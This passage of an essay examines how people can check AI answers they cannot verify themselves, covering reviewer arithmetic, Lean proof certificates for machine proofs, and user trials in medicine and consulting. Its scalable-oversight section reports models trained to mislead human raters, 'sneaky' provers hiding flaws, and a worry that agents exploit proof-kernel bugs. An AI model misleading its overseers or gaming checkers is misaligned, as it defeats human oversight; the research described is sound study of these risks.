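The multiplication confirms only that the factors are correct. It doesn't show how Lu found them. Lu had help from graphics processors and AI agents, according to kjfriedo in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, but Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, still had to ask whether Lu really did it with just "good old pencil and paper". The factors also don't show whether anyone's bank account is at risk. Most readers have to trust an estimate for that, such as the one from *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks the question.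 As of 1 December 2026, it put the 2,048-bit numbers now in standard use at about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896.

Solutions to old ciphers are nearly as easy to check, as long as they come with the key. A model could easily write a convincing eighteenth-century letter without deciphering anything, but anyone with the key can apply it to a few lines of the original and see whether the same words come out. Although a very short message may have several readable solutions, a fixed key that turns pages of symbols into sensible prose is very unlikely to be wrong. It helps if the person checking can read the language.

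A result often contains all you need to check it when it provides an example, but usually not when it rules out every example. You can quickly confirm that the 7:40 train will get you to a meeting on time, but to confirm that no train will, you have to go through the whole timetable. A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a formal proof, and it can do this kind of exhaustive checking for some very long arguments.

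Neither the number 385 nor most medical or legal advice is self-checking. The baker's script is somewhere in between, because she can add up one small batch of orders by hand and compare the totals, though this checks the script only on that batch.

### The arithmetic of second opinions

A user who can't check an answer can ask another person or model to check it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and never rejects a right answer. The reviewer removes 60 of the 100 wrong answers, so 940 answers pass, of which 900 / 940 = 95.7% are right. A second reviewer who independently catches 60% of the remaining 40 errors leaves 16, which raises the share of right answers to 900 / 916 = 98.3%. If the second reviewer misses exactly the errors the first one missed, all 40 remain and the share stays at 95.7%.

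The starting accuracy matters a great deal. This table also shows what the same reviewers achieve on harder questions, where the model is right only half the time:

| Reviewers | Passed answers that are right, starting from 90% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% |
| One | 95.7% | 71.4% |
| Two, independent | 98.3% | 86.2% |
| Two, with the same blind spots | 95.7% | 71.4% |

So a check by another model gives much less assurance on a hard question, where the user most needs it, than on an easy one. Reviewers may also do worse on hard questions, which would further lower the figures in the right-hand column.

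Real reviewers also reject some right answers. If the first reviewer rejects 10% of them, it throws out 90 right answers along with the 60 wrong ones. An answer that passes is still right 95.3% of the time, but most of the rejected answers were right too. A user who can't tell a good objection from a bad one will lose a lot of good work.

In Goldman's terms, passing an independent review multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 2.5, because a right answer always passes and a wrong one passes 40% of the time. Odds of 9 to 1 become 22.5 to 1 after one review and about 56 to 1 after two. Approval from a reviewer with the same blind spots leaves the odds unchanged, as does agreement from the guru's follower.

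Language models are probably somewhere between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If the second reviewer catches only a quarter of what the first one missed, 30 errors remain and the final figure is 96.8%, not 98.3%.

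*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that models are more likely to adopt a wrong answer when told that an expert endorses it, and that the effect is stronger the more senior the expert. They also become more confident in the error. Models that reason at length before answering were about as susceptible. Someone who asks a model to review a proof should therefore probably not mention that a professor has already approved it.

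When a model produces a promising argument, Idrissi asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, and then reads the argument critically. Idrissi doesn't treat the models' agreement as confirmation, because their errors are not independent. Their objections are still useful, because a mathematician can check them against the steps they concern.

A novice often can't do that last part, but can check some objections even without being able to check the original answer. If a reviewing model's objection is that the librarian's plan calls for 1,090 invitations and the branch has 500 members, she can confirm the problem at once. So it makes sense to ask a reviewer for a specific case in which the answer fails, not just a verdict.

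### Judging answers above one's own level

A person still has to decide what to believe, and several experiments have tested how well people do this when the questions are too hard for them. Training a model to produce answers that human raters approve of can make the decision harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that this training made models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People with a few minutes per question became more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming problems, so for them a convincing answer became weaker evidence of a correct one.

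One response is to train models to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small model to judge solutions and a larger one to write them. The larger model earned rewards in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that the small model accepted, and in a "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that fooled it. As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at spotting the sneaky ones. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its solutions as they had before the training.

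Another approach is to give the judge a critic. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise code. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with the critic found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. However, these reviewers could program, so they could assess the critic's objections, as Idrissi can and the baker could not.

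Debate between two models puts the judge in the position of Goldman's novice, who must decide which of two experts to believe. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. This gave the judges something they could check, which Goldman's novice often lacks.

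But these judges could have answered the questions themselves if they had been given the story and enough time. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on other kinds of task, using weaker models as the judges. Debate clearly helped when the judge was missing a text. The results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had the whole question but was less capable.

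The more recent results are also mixed. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19, on which many already had strong opinions. People who heard two models argue opposite sides were about 10% more accurate than those who heard from a single model. The benefit was 15.2% for people who started with mainstream views and 4.7% for sceptics. So debate can help people judge claims on a subject they care about, although it helped the sceptics less, and they needed it more.

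*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues, estimated how often weaker models can successfully oversee stronger ones as the gap in ability grows. It measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher can expect to take about ten of every eleven points. With a gap of that size, the overseers succeeded 51.7% of the time in debates, but only 10.0% of the time when they had to find a flaw that the stronger model had deliberately hidden in a program. These are games between opponents, and a model that is trying to help should be easier to oversee. A novice who can't tell which kind of model they are dealing with is safer asking for an answer they can check themselves.

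## Machine proofs in mathematics that people do not yet understand

In most subjects, someone who can't check an answer has to rely on evidence that its source is usually right. Mathematics offers better evidence, because a program can check every step of a proof, even one that nobody understands. In 2026 language models proved hundreds of theorems, some of them famous open problems. Mathematics is now the clearest case of people being certain of a result without understanding it.

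### How a proof checker works

The formal idea of a proof is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, restates the mathematician David Hilbert's definition. A proof is a list of statements. Each must either be an axiom, which is one of a fixed set of starting points, or follow from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "if A, then B". The last statement on the list is the theorem. Here is a fragment of such a list:

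1. 12 is a multiple of 4.
2. If 12 is a multiple of 4, then 12 is even.
3. 12 is even.

To test line 3, a program compares line 1 with the first half of line 2, and line 3 with the second half. Both match, so line 3 passes. The test does not depend on what "even" means. In a complete proof, lines 1 and 2 would also have to be justified from the axioms.

The rule that allows line 3 is not a line in the proof. The program just applies the rule, so Ryle's regress never starts.

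Lean is the proof checker mathematicians use most. Its logic is richer than Hilbert's, but it also checks proofs step by step. Lean is also a programming language, and Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives its library, Mathlib, as the main reason to use it, because Mathlib already contains a large body of verified mathematics. A person or a model writes a proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel has to accept it. Even if the model that wrote the proof is unreliable, a correct kernel will reject a false step.

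The kernel may have bugs of its own. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents have become very good at finding them. He had to publish two reports on such bugs in August 2026. One remedy is to run the same proof through several kernels written by different people. Another is to prove that a kernel works. Claude, supervised by the programmer Joachim Breitner, wrote a kernel called con-leche and a proof that it is consistent.

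That proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it, so users still have to trust that assumption and the kernel. The software that runs con-leche might also have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, since the same bug is very unlikely to affect both versions. Some people also worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug because that is easier than proving the theorem. Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that no agent has yet been seen trying this unless someone asked it to.

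### What people still have to judge

A kernel certifies that a proof establishes a certain formal statement. People have to judge whether the statement says what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean as:

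for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept it as a well-formed statement, but the kernel will reject any attempted proof.

A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the user remembers to exclude zero but types n = 4 instead of n ≥ 3. Fermat proved that case in the seventeenth century, so Lean would accept a version of his proof. The proof would be valid, but it would establish only the case n = 4, not Fermat's Last Theorem.

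An expert would spot either mistake in a one-line statement, but some theorems take thousands of lines to state. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups carefully, and he thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. This is reasonable evidence, since a mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false, but it is strange for mathematicians to have to rely on it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly would at best waste resources, and would more likely do lasting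 damage.

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about Lean code that an AI system has written:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does it prove that statement, and not some other one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it depend on a bug in the kernel?

### 722 manuscripts and 17 million lines

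OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) counts 372 major results among them, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI has retracted three of the manuscripts without Lean code because of a sign error.

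Buzzard's first question turned out to matter. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw a Lean file beside each of these manuscripts could easily have assumed that it did.

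The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann studied a function, ζ(s), in 1859 that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all its zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on the line where the real part of s is ½ (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. He posted a four-page note and a Lean archive, reportedly 17 million lines long, but no paper.

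A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. They could answer all four questions:

1. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the archive's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
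4. The official kernel, con-leche and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Few theorems have been checked so thoroughly, but nobody has read the proof. Alpöge's note put a written version at more than 250,000 pages, a figure he later called a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length as 60,000 pages. Reading that many pages at five minutes each, which is very fast for mathematics, would take 625 eight-hour days.

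People can use the theorem anyway. For example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes below x is wrong by less than

√x ln x / 8π

for every x from 2,657 upwards. Take x to be 1 followed by 100 zeros. The formula gives about 4.36 × 10⁹⁷ primes, and the error is less than 9.2 × 10⁵⁰, so roughly the first 46 of the answer's 98 digits are correct. Before November this depended on an unproved hypothesis. Mathematicians spent a century proving results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", as Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, points out, and they can now drop the "if".

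Mathematicians can apply and build on a theorem even if they don't yet understand its machine proof. But they can't yet adapt the proof to a related problem, and they can defend the theorem only by pointing to the checks on its proof.

### Why the odd numbers add up to squares

It is easier to see what a certificate leaves out in a proof of a few lines. The first odd number is 1, the first two add up to 1 + 3 = 4, the first three to 9 and the first four to 16. It looks as if the first n odd numbers always add up to n². Mathematicians can prove this by induction:

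- When n is 1, the sum is 1, which is 1².
- Suppose the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². So the first n + 1 odd numbers add up to (n + 1)².

The first step shows that the claim holds for 1. The second carries it from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on. A proof checker would accept this at once, and the proof leaves no doubt that the claim holds for every n. But a reader can agree with every line and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. Someone also had to guess n² before starting the proof, and the proof doesn't explain where that guess came from.

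Now build a square out of tiles. Each digit below is a tile, and shows which layer the tile belongs to:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

The square starts as one tile. Three more tiles make it 2 by 2, five more make it 3 by 3, and seven more make it 4 by 4. To enlarge a square of side n, you add n tiles along each of two sides and one in the corner, which is 2n + 1, the next odd number. You can see *why* the sum of consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 is a square, without having to guess the answer beforehand.

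The picture also helps when the problem changes to cubes. To enlarge a cube of side n to side n + 1, you cover three faces with n² small cubes each, fill three edges with n each, and add one at the corner. That takes 3n² + 3n + 1 small cubes. So 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 should be 4³, and it is 64. Someone who knew only the induction could prove this formula once they had it, but the induction would not have led them to it.

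The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers recalls in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that he played with these same differences between cubes when he was about 11, while trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He failed, but when his teachers later came to sequences of differences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

The 2n + 1 in the induction represents the layer of tiles in the picture, and anyone who has seen the picture will recognise it. A formal proof can therefore contain an explanation that its readers miss, and Alpöge's archive may contain one too.

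### What proofs are for

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the mathematician William Thurston's remark that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding". Thurston did not think theorems were the main product. Bessis's own experience fits this view. One of his best theorems was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the concepts that made it simple.

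The philosopher Yehuda Rav made a related claim about know-how in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999). Rav imagined a machine, Pythiagora, that instantly determines whether any mathematical statement is true, and thought it would be a disaster for mathematicians. Attempts to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, have produced methods that mathematicians use on many other problems. With Pythiagora, they would have had a "yes" or "no" but none of those methods. Rav compared theorems to headlines and concluded that proofs, more than theorems, carry mathematical knowledge, including the know-how for solving further problems.

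The Riemann hypothesis illustrates Rav's point well. According to Pagel, almost nobody doubted it, since computers had already confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros, so mathematicians learned little from hearing only that it is true. They wanted the ideas that a proof would bring.

But Alpöge and Claude produced a proof, which Pythiagora would not have done. If Rav is right, the proof's 17 million lines probably contain new methods. Pagel expects them to contain new links between areas of mathematics, and calls getting these out "the extraction problem". For now, mathematicians have what Ryle called museum-possession of the proof. They can cite it, but they can't use its methods on anything else.

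Mathematicians had a milder version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of more than a thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then took 1,200 hours to confirm that no such map could contain any of them.

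Boston Review recounts the reaction to the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem. Nobody seriously doubted the result, but the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko thought that accepting it meant changing the concept of proof. The mathematician Frank Bonsall said that a proof must give us "our own personal understanding", which is impossible if part of the argument is "hidden away in a box". Georges Gonthier later formalised the proof so that a computer could check all of it, but this did not address Bonsall's objection.

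In 1998 Thomas Hales completed a proof of the most efficient way to stack oranges, with the help of over 100,000 lines of code. The referees tried for years to verify it, then gave up. Hales then spent 11 years leading a team that formalised it. As *Boston Review* observes, nobody claimed that formalising the proof had improved anyone's understanding.

In both cases, people devised the plan and could explain why the computer's calculations would settle the question. With the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people do not yet understand the plan either. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude and presumably knows more about the proof than anyone else. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

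### Is understanding the goal?

By the time of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians had been arguing about machine proofs for months. In June, a group of researchers had published guidelines called the Leiden Declaration. In September, OpenAI announced that it had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Three days later, on 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published their own declaration. One of them, Tao (2026), gives the full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

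The declaration states that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook. Solving problems was therefore "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The signatories fear that if companies pursue solutions for their own sake, solving problems may replace understanding as the goal. They also object to rushed announcements that leave no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work.

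More than 7,200 people signed within five days. Gowers did not, although he agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from thinking about a problem even if they don't solve it. His main reason is that mathematicians want different things. Some solve problems to understand, while others, including him, want understanding largely because it helps them solve problems. He doesn't want to tell a large share of his colleagues that their temperament is wrong.

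Gowers is surely right that individual mathematicians have different motives, but this doesn't settle what the rest of us should want from mathematics. He suspects that most signatories care more about what mathematicians understand collectively. A problem-solver may also have reason to worry. If understanding is what helps people solve the next problem, a solution without it leaves them no better prepared, unless they plan to use the machine again.

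Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a more optimistic reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before and will change again. Mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully understood, and the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is too long for any one person to take in. He argues that if they can build on a colleague's theorem without mastering its proof, they can build on a machine's. Nguyen also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", noting that navigators once struggled to work out their longitude, but few people regret that satellites now do it for them.

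The point about borrowed theorems is sound and fits Hardwig's account of epistemic dependence. But when mathematicians rely on a colleague's theorem, somebody understands each part of its proof, and they can ask that person whether the method would work on a slightly different problem. Likewise, engineers understand satellite navigation even if drivers don't. Nobody can yet answer such questions about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

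In the same collection, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results but thinks the declaration is too lenient toward mathematicians. Universities have long judged them by how many papers they publish, so it is odd to blame machines for being good at producing results. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have earned.

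### Is it a proof?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further and dispute the word "proof" itself. Proofs are special, they argue, because anyone with the right training can in principle check one for themselves, even though mathematicians often trust one another in practice. For this reason, they think a proof must be something people can understand and share if it is to justify a mathematical belief.

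A person with a big enough computer can run the checkers on the archive, though the archive doesn't let anybody follow the argument. They have to trust the machine and the software, but they don't have to take the word of Alpöge or anyone else that the proof is valid. Few people have such a computer. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory, and he had to borrow one with 96 processor cores. Most people will therefore rely on someone else's report of the check, as they do with most long proofs by humans.

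A readable argument can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Mathematicians could read this draft, but they could not rely on it as they could on Alpöge's proof. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. We could reserve "proof" for arguments that people can follow and call the archive a certificate, without changing how certain the Riemann hypothesis is. Whether the archive counts as a proof also depends on whether people must be able to follow a proof now or only in principle. If being able to follow it in principle is enough, the archive may already qualify, since each step is explicit.

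Nesterov's essay, which appeared in September, can be used to defend machine proofs. Hilbert's definition of proof doesn't mention a reader. Nesterov compares the case with software, where people readily call something a program even if nobody can explain how it works. No human can say what a neural network has learned about chess, yet it beats grandmasters. Mathematicians have also used Hilbert's definition to boast that their truths are absolute. Nesterov calls this boast "a convenient lie" and believes that no mathematician has ever submitted a paper that strictly follows the definition. It would be awkward for mathematicians to keep citing Hilbert's standard while refusing to count a proof that meets it.

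The comparison with software is limited, though. People can benefit from a chess program's ability without understanding it, because it gives them good moves in any position. Running a proof through a checker only tells them that the proof is valid, and they have to read the proof to get anything else of value from it.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman asks whether a certificate gives people knowledge. He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority" and says he doesn't *know* they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

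Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every claim the prover hasn't established. Lean automates the sceptic's role. But when Friedman was a student, his teachers challenged claims they seldom doubted, and defending those claims was part of his training. People can also learn by doubting their own ideas. For example, someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will fail, and in failing will come to see why it can cross at no more than two.

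This is a good description of what users don't get from a certificate, but "appeal to authority" is less apt. A certificate from several independent checkers is much stronger evidence than an eminent professor's opinion, and other people can repeat the check. Friedman's standard for knowledge is also so demanding that, by it, mathematicians wouldn't know most of the theorems they cite, and the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example wouldn't know what their experiment found.

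### Ideas that people worked out afterwards

People may still come to understand a machine's proof after they know that it is correct, and some already have. Suppose a company wants to connect villages by cable as cheaply as possible and knows the cost of each possible cable. Computer scientists call the cheapest network a minimum spanning tree. The company could find it by going through the cables from cheapest to most expensive and laying each one unless it would close a loop. But sorting the cables by price takes extra time, and researchers wanted a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of cables. They had one that makes random choices. The best known method without random choices was slower by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone will build.

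*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Song (2026), removed that factor in November. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes their account that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they carefully verified the ideas, then simplified and clarified them.

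The new method will hardly speed anything up in practice, so it is valuable mostly for what people can learn from it. The model supplied the ideas, and people then did the work that Thurston valued. It is hard to simplify an argument without understanding it fairly well, because you have to know what you can leave out. Our only evidence of how they divided the work is their own account, but they had little reason to understate their part.

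The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is an even better example, because the people who explained it were not the ones who found it. The conjecture implies that ordinary computers can efficiently imitate a certain kind of quantum algorithm on most inputs. David Turturean found the proof with an AI research system and an unreleased Anthropic model, then gave it to four computer scientists. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, organised it into four main steps and related each to earlier work. They deliberately proved weaker numerical bounds to bring out the key ideas, and included a simple proof of a special case of one step. People who can vary a proof like this have clearly understood a good deal of it. They also had help from Anthropic's public models, so AI can shorten the work of understanding a proof even when AI helped produce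 it.

Sometimes people understand a machine-assisted result as soon as they have it. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), a paper on using many computers at once to find nearly the shortest network connecting a set of points, credits its main ideas to discussions between its authors and GPT-6 Astra. The authors then verified everything themselves.

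People have begun to understand other proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, sent her husband, Scott Aaronson, her first impressions on the night OpenAI released its proof. She found the proof "horribly written" and impossible to read without AI help. When she asked Astra for two central claims about one part of the construction, it assembled them from all over the manuscript. She could already say that the proof rests on a completely new and bizarre code, and she suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

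Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. The theorem compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of even a large grid quickly. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The next day, Aaronson reported that the two proofs seemed to use similar techniques, a kind of compression followed by a very old trick called diagonalisation. He stressed how little he understood so far, but people can already learn more from his description than they could from a certificate.

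These cases refute the general claim that people cannot understand machine proofs, but they may be unusually favourable. Specialists cared about each of these problems, and the arguments were short enough for a few people to work through. If each of OpenAI's 372 results took four people a month to digest, the total would be 124 person-years of work. Mathematicians could manage that between them, but some results may not interest anyone enough to study them, and new ones keep arriving. The Fields medallists similarly wrote that without willing mathematicians, the machines' ideas "would never become fully alive".

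The Riemann archive is far longer. Alpöge has said that he let it grow because he finds big numbers funny, and he bets that most of it is unnecessary. Letovsky, who wrote a thesis in the 1980s on how people and machines understand programs, suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) that an opaque proof may have a shorter and clearer equivalent. For instance, if the same pattern of reasoning occurs a thousand times, one could name it, prove it once and refer to it from then on.

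A program could do much of this shortening, and a kernel could confirm after each change that the proof still works. But even a short proof can be hard to understand. The induction for the odd numbers has only two steps, and most people still need the picture as well. Someone will still have to find the equivalent of that picture for the Riemann hypothesis, and Aaronson expects that to take years.

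## Trials of people using AI answers

The people now working through machine proofs are specialists who chose those problems. Most people who ask a language model a question know far less about the subject. Step 3 of the claim was that a person without understanding cannot use such a result properly. Researchers have tested parts of this step by giving some people a model and a problem outside their field, then comparing them with people who had the same problem but no model.

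### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine they had fallen ill at home. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache while at the cinema with friends. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named every medical condition they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

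Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no model. People assigned no model could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without models as for people using them. If one in three model users named one, about 47% of people without models would have. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, and all of them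 tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

Much of the loss happened before the model gave any advice. In conversation with a participant, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, compared with about 95% when given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. Someone who doesn't know that it matters how suddenly a headache came on may write only that their head hurts. Doctors ask about such things because patients can't be expected to know what to mention. Other participants narrowed the conversation with questions like "Could this be related to stress?"

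The models also made errors. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem.

The rest of the loss happened after the model answered. At most about half of the people whose model mentioned a relevant condition included one in their final answer. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

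A few participants used the models better. Some steered the conversation away from a mistake, and one seems to have held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it. This is a good test for a novice because it requires no medical knowledge.

The people without models did better than those with them, although neither group understood medicine, so a lack of medical understanding does not explain the difference. A health website may have helped the people without models by listing the symptoms of each condition, including some they would not have thought to mention, but the trial did not test this.

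Medical training doesn't guarantee good use of a model either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better on diagnosis problems than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a much larger gain in a trial with 68 students. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, and those without did so 32.4% of the time. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students knew more medicine than Bean's participants, but they also had different cases, so we can't tell how much of their success came from their training.

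The trial also shows that tests of a model on its own poorly predict how well its users will do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did well on different scenarios than people did.

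The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now very old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. A model that prompted users for missing symptoms could prevent the first loss even if they understood no more than before. The second loss might shrink if the model clearly identified its most likely suggestion. The participants were also paid £2.25 to describe somebody else's symptoms. Real patients have more reason to take care, though they may also be frightened.

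### Consultants doing data science

Patients have to put their symptoms into words, but in office work the problem often arrives in a file that the worker can give to the model. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, tested how far this gets people in a trial at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in spring 2024. They gave half the consultants GPT-4, through ChatGPT, and a short course in using it. The other half had a course in using Google and websites where programmers answer each other's questions. In all, 487 consultants completed two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each:

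- **Coding:** clean and combine two sets of sales data in the programming language Python, then find the five customers with the highest average cost.
- **Statistics:** find the mistakes in a plan for analysing data, interpret some graphs and work out probabilities.
- **Prediction:** use the results of past football matches to work out how predictable each match was.

BCG's data scientists did the same tasks without AI. The table shows how many percentage points the consultants' average scores were below theirs.

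| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 |

The designers chose tasks that ChatGPT would get wrong on its own, so the consultants must have contributed something. Most had never coded or knew only the basics, but they probably knew how to clean data in a spreadsheet. They would have had a good idea of what the code should do, even if they couldn't write it.

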